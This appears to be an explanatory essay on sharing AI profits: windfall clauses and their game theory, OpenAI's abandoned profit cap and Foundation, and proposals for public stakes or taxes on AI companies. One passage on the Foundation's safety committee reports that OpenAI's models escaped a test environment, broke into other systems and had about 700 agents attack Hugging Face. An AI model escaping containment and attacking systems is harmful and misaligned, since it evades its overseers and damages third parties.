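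None of this helps if the company is too powerful for the courts to control. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with windfall profits could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing a country with reliable courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. That access would spread AI capability, which sharing money alone does not. A model good enough to win a trillion-dollar lawsuit might well be one that safety restrictions would otherwise keep inside the company.

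### Who would hand out the money

Companies have sometimes had trouble giving away a windfall. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits, a decision in which the people of the Congo had no say.

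A distributor has to spend the money well and resist pressure from governments, and the people it serves have to accept its authority. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. One, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would have experts in fields such as public health choose the most effective projects. To prevent corruption, it could require several managers to approve each grant and forbid them to favor their own countries. It could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misuse the money.

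A Windfall Trust would instead make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could pay everyone directly or invest for later generations, and beneficiaries could take the trustees to court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up trusts in several countries so that the company could stop paying any that a government seized. The trust gives people a clearer right to the money than the expert fund does, but it may do less good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found malaria prevention and some other health programs more cost-effective than cash.

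The proposed AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and could buy access to existing models and computing power. Of the three, it fits least well with safety restrictions, because its teams might need the models that developers were withholding.

The company also has an interest in the choice, since it has to agree to the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company might have some influence over the spending, which would make signing more attractive but would also give the winner of an AI race more power.

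### Whether it would make a race safer

Like other ways of sharing money, a windfall clause does not itself spread AI capabilities. But it pays out only after a company has won the AI race. Until then, it can make AI development safer only if companies expect the payment and take more care as a result.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to examine whether companies would keep to a windfall clause. They build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a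 rival wins without a disaster. Here *e* is the company's "enmity", or how much it minds losing, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

When every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's 0.4. So if the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it.

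A windfall clause makes losing less bad because the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Companies may not like the causes that receive it, so the model includes a "donation enmity" *d*, which is 0 if they value the donations as much as their own profits and 1 if they consider them as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces enmity from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). In the example, if the winner gives away half and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.72, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff also rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even after the donation.

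To get companies to join, Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up profits alone. They find that companies often do best by promising the whole prize. No company would then have a reason to cut corners on safety, so the chance of disaster would be zero and each would be sure of 1 − *d*. A company would sign if 1 − *d* was more than it could expect from an ordinary race.

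This is why companies join more readily when competition is more dangerous. The model's standard case has two companies, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58, so companies sign if *d* is below about 0.42. With five companies, the chance of disaster is 45% and the average payoff is 0.33, so they sign if *d* is below about 0.67. They would then accept a clause even if they liked its causes less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to win support for a clause, since the negotiations might fail.

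They also find that companies seldom want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would like to promise less. But this finding applies only during the race. The model assumes the winner pays afterward, even though it could then keep everything.

The benefit also depends on companies promising much more than O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate. In the example above, giving away just under 10%, as in their $5 trillion case, would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 57%. And every serious competitor would have to sign, including companies in rival countries and perhaps governments.

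Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a clause could make companies race harder. The money would come out of the profits of a broad group of shareholders, but in practice the winning company's managers would probably decide where it went. Ben West, a commenter whose summary Larks endorsed, gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of the company and so would get 10% of the profits without a clause. With a clause that takes half, the executive gets 5% and also chooses the causes that receive another 50%. The executive could not use that money for personal spending but could use it to promote political causes. Rival executives who hate those causes would have more reason to do whatever it takes to win. They would also earn less from any shares in the winner that their pension funds hold, which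 would make losing harder to accept.

The disagreement comes from two assumptions. Bova and colleagues treat a company as a single decision-maker that values all its profits, while Larks focuses on the executive who makes the decisions and would receive only a small part of the profits if they weren't donated. Bova and colleagues also assume that winners and losers have the same opinion of the donations, which makes sense if an independent body spends the money on causes that nearly everyone supports. Larks expects the winner to choose the causes and the losers to dislike them.

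Changing the second assumption is enough to reverse the result. Suppose that in the earlier example the winner still gives away half, but values the donations as much as its own profits (*d* = 0), while the losers think them nearly as bad as a disaster (*d* = 0.9). By the model's logic, the leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to about 0.29, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 71%.

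Larks's objection is therefore mostly about the distributor. Another commenter pointed out that all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches put the money outside the company's control. Larks replied that the criticism was about how companies would probably carry out the idea. In March 2023, Larks knew of no company that had both signed such a clause and set up a legally binding trust. Larks thinks it would help if all the companies agreed on the same beneficiaries in advance. One option Larks lists, equal cash payments to everyone, is close to the Windfall Trust. Companies that wanted a clause to make the race safer would have to agree on the beneficiaries before anyone was winning, and give up the influence over spending that might have persuaded them to sign.

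## What became of OpenAI's profit cap and similar company promises?

OpenAI's profit cap, adopted in 2019, is the closest any leading developer has come to a windfall clause. OpenAI limited what investors could earn and promised everything above the limit to a nonprofit. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and gave the nonprofit shares in the company instead.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but by 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example from Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*, someone who invests $10 million can get back at most $1 billion. Any further profit would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission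 was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

A limit that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, but its founders were planning for that. They expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than OpenAI would owe to investors and employees. Most of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

The terms also protected the nonprofit's decisions. Only a minority of its board could hold stakes in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and it reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes".

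### How OpenAI changed it

OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple, and at first it seems to have done so. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the public evidence, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Microsoft negotiated its own terms. Fortune (2024) reported that under the 2023 deal, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment.

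The online post also cites 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap of 10 times the investment would reach 62 times after ten years and 383 times after twenty. The cap would then limit returns only if the investment grew by much more than 20% a year.

The 2025 restructuring ended the caps. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Daily Upside put the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, with employees and other investors holding the other 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose the number of shares covered by the warrant when it announced the deal.

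### What the nonprofit gave up

Suppose a single investor puts $1 billion into a company under a 100-fold cap, and the nonprofit receives everything above the cap. Let *V* be the total the company eventually pays its owners, in billions of dollars. The investor takes the first $100 billion, so the nonprofit gets *V* − 100, or nothing if *V* is below 100. With a 26% stake instead, it would get 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* is 100/0.74, or about $135 billion.

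OpenAI had many investors with different caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion. That total moves the crossing point to about $368 billion.

| Company's total value | Nonprofit gets, if caps total $100 billion | Nonprofit gets, if caps total $272 billion | Nonprofit gets, with a 26% stake |
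|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $0 | $35 billion |
| $368 billion | $268 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $978 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Below the crossing point, the restructuring helps the nonprofit, which would otherwise have had to wait until investors had received their full return. Above it, 74 cents of every extra dollar goes to investors and employees instead of the nonprofit. The nonprofit gave up most of the gains from extreme success, which the cap was meant to share, in exchange for a more secure share of ordinary success. The warrant could narrow the gap at very high values, but closing it at $5 trillion would require raising the nonprofit's share to almost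 95%.

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the time, which was above the crossing point. Calculating the old claim's worth from that valuation also understates it, because the valuation averages over very different futures. If OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, a 26% stake would still be worth $130 billion on average, but the claim to everything above the caps would be worth half of $728 billion, or $364 billion. The nonprofit's loss would be $234 billion, close to Mowshowitz's minimum estimate of $250 billion.

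Mowshowitz calls this theft, but the calculation depends on the caps staying fixed. If they all rose by 20% a year from 2025, they would total about $1.7 trillion by 2035, and the crossing point would be about $2.3 trillion. A company that paid out $1.25 trillion would then owe the nonprofit nothing under the caps. Mowshowitz also thinks Levine's total was too low, and a higher total makes the stake look better. If the reports of rising caps are right, OpenAI may have given away much of the public's claim in 2023, two years before the restructuring that critics attacked.

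### Whether the cap had to go

In a statement before the deal closed, OpenAI defended the change by saying that it would let the company raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. SoftBank had made a $30 billion investment conditional on the conversion, according to The Daily Upside. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal gave OpenAI access to the full funding that SoftBank, Thrive and others had promised.

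A smaller share of a much larger company can be worth more. Using Levine's total, 26% of a $1.25 trillion company is worth as much to the nonprofit as its old claim on a $597 billion company. If the caps would have kept OpenAI's value below $597 billion, the nonprofit benefited from their removal.

Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have sold new shares without a cap and kept the caps on money it had already received. He also doubts that earlier investors would have demanded refunds, since those who invested at valuations under $200 billion now held stakes in a company valued at $500 billion. This is a good reply to the argument about fundraising, but it is less convincing as an account of what OpenAI could have negotiated, because Microsoft could block the restructuring and had little reason to approve one that left its own cap in place.

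Investors could bargain for themselves, but the directors who bargained for the public also ran OpenAI. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware attorney general issued a statement of no objection to the restructuring plan, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court. In exchange, they obtained commitments that mostly concern control of the company rather than the nonprofit's share of the money.

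### The Foundation's money

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. The shares are probably worth more today. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though selling new shares tends to reduce the Foundation's percentage.

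The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its assets. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on disease research, reducing AI's risks, and other areas. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that this is less than 1% of a stake it valued at close to $200 billion. American law would require a private foundation to spend 5%, or $10 billion.

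The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, it cannot easily sell shares in an unlisted company, and it started 2025 with only $14 million on hand. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a charity that exists to spread AGI's benefits has little reason to wait. The Foundation's directors also choose whom to help, so no one has a right to a payment, whereas beneficiaries of the proposed Windfall Trust would.

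### The Foundation's powers over safety

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release. The California Attorney General (2025) secured a rule that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

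The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for two delays to model releases, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no resistance from the company.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other computer systems. Not For Private Gain says about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible. Earlier that month, the agents had crashed an internal server, and OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about these earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they had dedicated staff.

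Kolter was also the only Foundation director not on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director by late October 2026 but had not named one by September.

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general that month. It rated five as met and three as potentially broken. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. These critics had strong reason to look for violations and found no clear one, but they could not verify much of OpenAI's compliance.

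### The lawsuit and the stock market listing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued after the three-year deadline, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS.

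The dispute over the deadline for suing shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company weakens in stages. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's investment removed the caps, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. If a court counts the time from the first change, the deadline can pass before outsiders see how much the promise has been weakened, but counting from the last change means companies can never be sure that an old dispute is over.

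OpenAI's plans to go public may change the Foundation's position again. The company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). By December it had postponed the listing until the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected.

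Listing OpenAI on the stock market would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares and spend the proceeds, but it would also bring in shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that, after a listing, the Foundation will still have the right to choose directors and the safety committee will still have the right to stop releases.

### What other developers have promised

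Anthropic's binding commitments are more about who controls the company than who receives its profits. It is a public benefit corporation, and its legal structure gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the right to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust does not entitle the public to any of Anthropic's profits.

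Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could amount to a great deal of money, but the founders choose the causes and the timing, and the pledge does not cover what outside investors earn. Each founder's pledge is only a statement of intent unless that founder has already transferred the shares or signed an enforceable agreement.

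Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made any binding promise to share profits. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure from Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made a personal pledge in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC, when Musk was already suing OpenAI over its mission.

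A company can bind itself more tightly than any of these developers has. When an employee of OpenAI compared its new structure to those of Anthropic and the clothing company Patagonia, Mowshowitz pointed out that all of Patagonia's profits go to charitable causes.

### Safety commitments under the same pressure

Safety commitments cost investors money too. A company that delays a model loses sales and may lose customers to a competitor, so investors who can bargain away a profit cap may also press for weaker safety rules. OpenAI made an especially expensive promise in its charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help that project instead. The promise is still on the company's website, but OpenAI has given little sign of how it would keep it.

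OpenAI's safety frameworks suggest that companies may narrow such promises when they become enforceable. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as cyberattacks. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize the company for breaking this second framework, which Not For Private Gain found narrower than the first. It leaves out the commitment to halt development and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders.

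Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down", but a modest promise that a state can enforce may protect people better than an ambitious one that the company can rewrite. The voluntary framework still has some effect, since OpenAI paused part of its training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyberattacks.

The attorneys general let OpenAI drop the cap but required it to keep the nonprofit's safety powers, which suggests that a company's promise lasts longer when an outsider can refuse to free the company from it. Those powers now belong to the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. If delaying a release cut 1% from a $1.25 trillion valuation, a 26% stake would lose $3.25 billion, more than three times the minimum the Foundation planned to give away in a year. The cap would not have removed this conflict,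 because the nonprofit would have received every dollar above it. OpenAI's agreement with California forbids the committee to consider such losses, but most of the people who must follow that rule also sit on the company's board.

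## Should governments take the public's share through ownership or taxes?

A government can tax AI companies or own part of them instead of waiting for them to promise the public a share. Both ideas entered mainstream American politics in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and President Donald Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. OpenAI has discussed giving up 5% of its shares. Either method could raise far more than companies have given voluntarily, but it would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

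### How a public wealth fund works

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets and spends the returns on citizens or pays the returns out to them. The usual model for an AI fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund. It invests part of the state's oil revenue, and the state pays residents a yearly dividend. Sanders's summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the fund at over $89 billion and its 2025 dividend at $1,000 per resident.

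Norway saves its oil money in a much larger fund, but it spends the returns through the government budget instead of sending people checks. Oil companies there pay a 78% tax on their profits. The fund invests only abroad, and the government normally spends about 3% of its value each year, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation.

Alaska and Norway already had a right to their oil, but an AI company's shares belong to its investors and employees. A government therefore has to buy the shares, accept them as a gift or take them as a tax. Buying is hard to justify for a government that is already in debt. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right warn that the United States, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow more to pay for a fund. Sanders would take the shares as a tax, arguing that AI companies built their models from a public resource, humanity's collective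 knowledge.

Oil funds also reduce risk, because they exchange one commodity for shares in thousands of companies, but an AI fund would concentrate the public's money in one industry. That concentration could help workers. If AI replaces many of them and its owners grow rich, the fund will be worth most when people most need it, and if AI disappoints, more people will still have their wages. But AI could take people's jobs without making its developers rich, for example if competition keeps prices low and most of the gains go to customers.

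AI shares also differ from oil, which brings in cash when a country sells it. Fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their money instead of paying dividends, so a fund would have to sell some of its shares to pay citizens.

### Half of the companies

Sanders introduced his bill on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, of 50% of the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including sales of computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business.

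The idea comes from law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who explain in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that companies would issue new shares to pay the tax. A company would have to double its number of shares for the public to end up with half of it. An investor who owned 10% would then own 5%, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% would become 13%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the legality of taxes paid in kind by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. A tax of half a company is much larger, and shareholders would probably challenge it as confiscation.

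Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay the Treasury 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The checks would be smaller if Congress spent some of the money on health care, education or housing, as the bill allows. The estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, at its reported $1.25 trillion valuation, would supply less than a tenth of the fund, so most of it would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and data center owners.

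According to the summary, if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is misleading because the government, as half owner, would take half of any loss, even though it would not have paid for its shares. Payments to the public would then fall.

The fund's influence would probably shrink too. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, which would reduce its 50% stake to about 30% after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a fund this large could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence, which seems optimistic over a decade.

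Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI businesses abroad. Under the bill's rules, a company that moved offshore would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but these rules would not cover a company founded abroad. The threshold also discourages growth, because a company whose AI sales rose from $199 million to $200 million would lose half its equity. Investors would expect that loss and pay less for shares in young companies, so the tax could discourage new competitors long after the largest developers had paid it.

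Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Even if Congress passed it, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### Trump's "partnership" and OpenAI's 5%

Trump has praised public ownership without settling on a plan. On June 5 he told reporters that giving Americans a "partnership in this revolution" would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). No legal mechanism for this existed at that point (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). His administration has acquired shares in other companies, including the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries. These stakes are a poor model for sharing benefits because the income goes back to the government with no use defined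 in advance (Fortune, 2026), so nothing directs it to people who lose work to AI.

In April, OpenAI had made its own proposal for a national fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and AI companies would provide part of the initial money. The Next Web (2026) reports that the paper also suggests taxes on automated labor and trials of a 32-hour working week. OpenAI does not commit itself to any of these ideas, and its web page for the paper describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory".

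In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed a more specific offer than its earlier one, which was to give the US government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same percentage into a fund modeled on Alaska's. The Decoder reported that the talks had lasted more than a year but were still "conceptual", and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

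At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion. Distributed once, that would be about $184 for each American, or $7.50 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each American would receive about $9 annually, or each person on earth about 38 cents.

Contributions from other developers would help, but 5% of each company could not replace many lost wages. To pay every American $1,000 a year at the same payout rate, the fund would need $6.8 trillion. The companies giving 5% would together have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Altman's proposal therefore offers a modest dividend unless AI companies become many times more valuable.

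A smaller version has advanced further. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also plans AI data centers, has announced that it will give one share to every active Trump Account, a government-backed investment account for American children. According to Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Give One Share to Millions of US Children*, Musk pledged to match the gift. SpaceX's gift spreads ownership without a fund, but only to children with accounts, and a single share gives its owner almost no say in the company.

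### Anthropic's position

Sanders's summary overstates what Anthropic did when it says the company "similarly proposed" wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed such funds among ideas from outside experts for a fast-moving scenario with dramatic job losses, and said the ideas were not necessarily the company's own positions.

Anthropic (2026) went somewhat further in June with a policy framework for the United States. The company supports investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, and wants policymakers to let these be funded partly with shares in AI companies. It would start the accounts now, while unemployment is low, so that they have time to grow. It also lists wealth funds, a universal basic income and taxes on AI use as possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, but says it is "not yet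 ready to advocate" them. It accepts, however, that AI companies with transformative returns have an obligation to ensure that others share in those returns.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts more emphasis on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could pay for long-term income support through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He does not say which companies are relevant or what rate they should pay. Anthropic's statements are therefore a weaker commitment than a signed windfall clause, although they may make it harder for the company to oppose such taxes later.

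### Taxing AI instead

Governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so if AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue could shrink relative to the economy just as more people need support. Governments could respond with new taxes on all profits, on only unusually high profits, or on the use of AI.

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in revenue and $100 billion of invested capital, and the government considers a 10% return on that capital normal. The table compares three taxes, each applied alone: a 21% tax on all profits (the current federal rate), a 50% tax on profits above the normal $10 billion, and a 5% tax on revenue from AI services.

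| Company's profit | 21% tax on profits | 50% tax on excess profits | 5% tax on AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.1 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $60 billion | $12.6 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |

The excess-profits tax is closest to a windfall clause, since it takes little from ordinary success and a lot from extraordinary success. However, it is difficult to decide what level of profit counts as normal. An investor who backs ten risky companies may need one enormous success to make up for nine failures, and a tax that looks only at the successful company will treat most of that return as excess. Under both taxes on profits, as under a windfall clause, a developer can also owe nothing for years by spending its revenue on computing power.

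A tax on AI use is harder to avoid in this way. A government could charge it on revenue, computing power, or the tokens that models process and produce. But a company would have to pay it even when losing money, and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. That would make AI more expensive for clinics and schools, which works against sharing benefits through access.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think the best tax may change as AI advances. As Anthropic describes their proposal, a tax on tokens sold to people makes sense while people are the main consumers. If AI systems came to use a large part of the economy's resources, governments might need to tax computing power and other hardware, even though that would distort investment.

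A government can collect money earlier by owning shares than by taxing profits. A company that earns nothing today may still be worth a trillion dollars because investors expect future profits, and a public fund can sell some of its shares at that valuation. A profit tax raises nothing until the company makes a profit, and Congress may have lowered the rate by then. However, the government misses any later gains on the shares it sells, while a tax still applies to later profits as long as the law remains in force.

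### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the share price rises, and fast releases and high prices for AI services usually raise it. But the same government may have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raised this conflict when news broke of OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* noted that the news came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The talks had begun over a year earlier, so OpenAI did not start them to get that model approved. Still, a company that offers its regulator billions of dollars in shares has an obvious reason to hope for favorable treatment.

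The severity of the conflict depends partly on the size of the stake. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 1%, a 5% stake would lose $625 million, which is small for the federal government. If a strict safety rule cut the value of all the companies in Sanders's fund by 20%, the fund would lose $1.4 trillion and each American's payment would fall by about $200 a year. Voters would notice the smaller checks, but they wouldn't see any catastrophe the rule might have prevented. Alaskans have argued bitterly over their dividend since the governor roughly halved it in 2016.

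Taxes create some of the same conflict. A 21% tax on profits already gives the government a larger claim on a profitable AI company's earnings than a 5% stake would. But a tax covers every company, while shares in one developer give the government a reason to favor it over the others. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic could make money by holding back Anthropic's models. Equal contributions from every developer, as Altman proposes, would remove most of that incentive.

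Bearer-Friend and Polcz see ownership as a way to gain oversight. They say the Sanders bill guarantees the fund seats on company boards. A director can question unfinished projects and examine systems the company uses only internally, whereas a regulator often sees only what companies must report by law. Seven commissioners would manage the fund, including one with expertise in AI safety and one who represents public safety. Sanders said he wants the public to have the power to "slow it down" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

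This is a real advantage, but voting shares alone would not provide it. Shareholders elect directors and rarely vote on whether to release a model, so the fund's power over safety would depend on its board seats and on what the law let its directors consider. The commissioners would also have to promote worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, so a majority could sincerely decide that a release was worth the risk.

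Common ownership might also slow a race between American companies. A fund that owned half of every large developer would gain little when one took customers from another, so its directors would have less reason to cut safety testing to win. They would also have less reason to compete on price, which would make AI more expensive. The fund would still profit if American companies beat foreign rivals, so it could make an international race worse.

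Governments can do much of this oversight without ownership. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He would add protections against political favoritism. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the government forcing Anthropic to take its Fable model offline as an example of unpredictable regulation, but it also shows that a government can stop a model without controlling the company's board.

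### Separating the two jobs

Non-voting shares would keep officials from running AI companies for political ends, but they would not solve the conflict over safety regulation. The government would still gain from a higher share price, and it would lose the oversight that ownership was supposed to bring. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object to a voluntary deal partly for this reason. They expect such a deal to produce non-voting stakes or revenue-sharing contracts that companies and officials negotiate in private and that a later administration could undo. They call this approach corruption. The secrecy they describe is a good reason to insist on legislation, though legislation could also create non-voting shares.

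A separate manager helps more. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but an independent agency regulates safety offshore. Sanders's commission would have members from both parties and strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the president would nominate its members and the Treasury would receive the payments. A safer arrangement would also leave release decisions to an agency whose officials neither manage the fund nor spend its income, and would forbid them to consider the fund's losses.

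Congress could weaken the link between any one safety decision and the public's payments. If the fund based its payout on its average value over five years, a 20% fall would initially reduce a $1,000 payment by $40 rather than $200. The fund could also gradually sell its AI shares and invest the proceeds in a broad portfolio, as Alaska and Norway do with oil money. The public would give up some of the gains if AI companies became extraordinarily valuable, but its income would depend less on letting them release every model quickly.

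### People outside the fund

The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a fund for its residents leaves out most of the people who bear the risks of AI. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" because AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity. But his bill would pay the full dividend to an American who had never written a word online and nothing to a Kenyan writer whose work helped to train a model.

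Dividing Sanders's $350 billion a year among everyone on earth would give each person about $42. Few American voters would accept such a cut to their own payments, but the fund could instead send a tenth of its payout to the world's poorest 800 million people. They would each get about $44 a year, and Americans could still receive more than $900 each.

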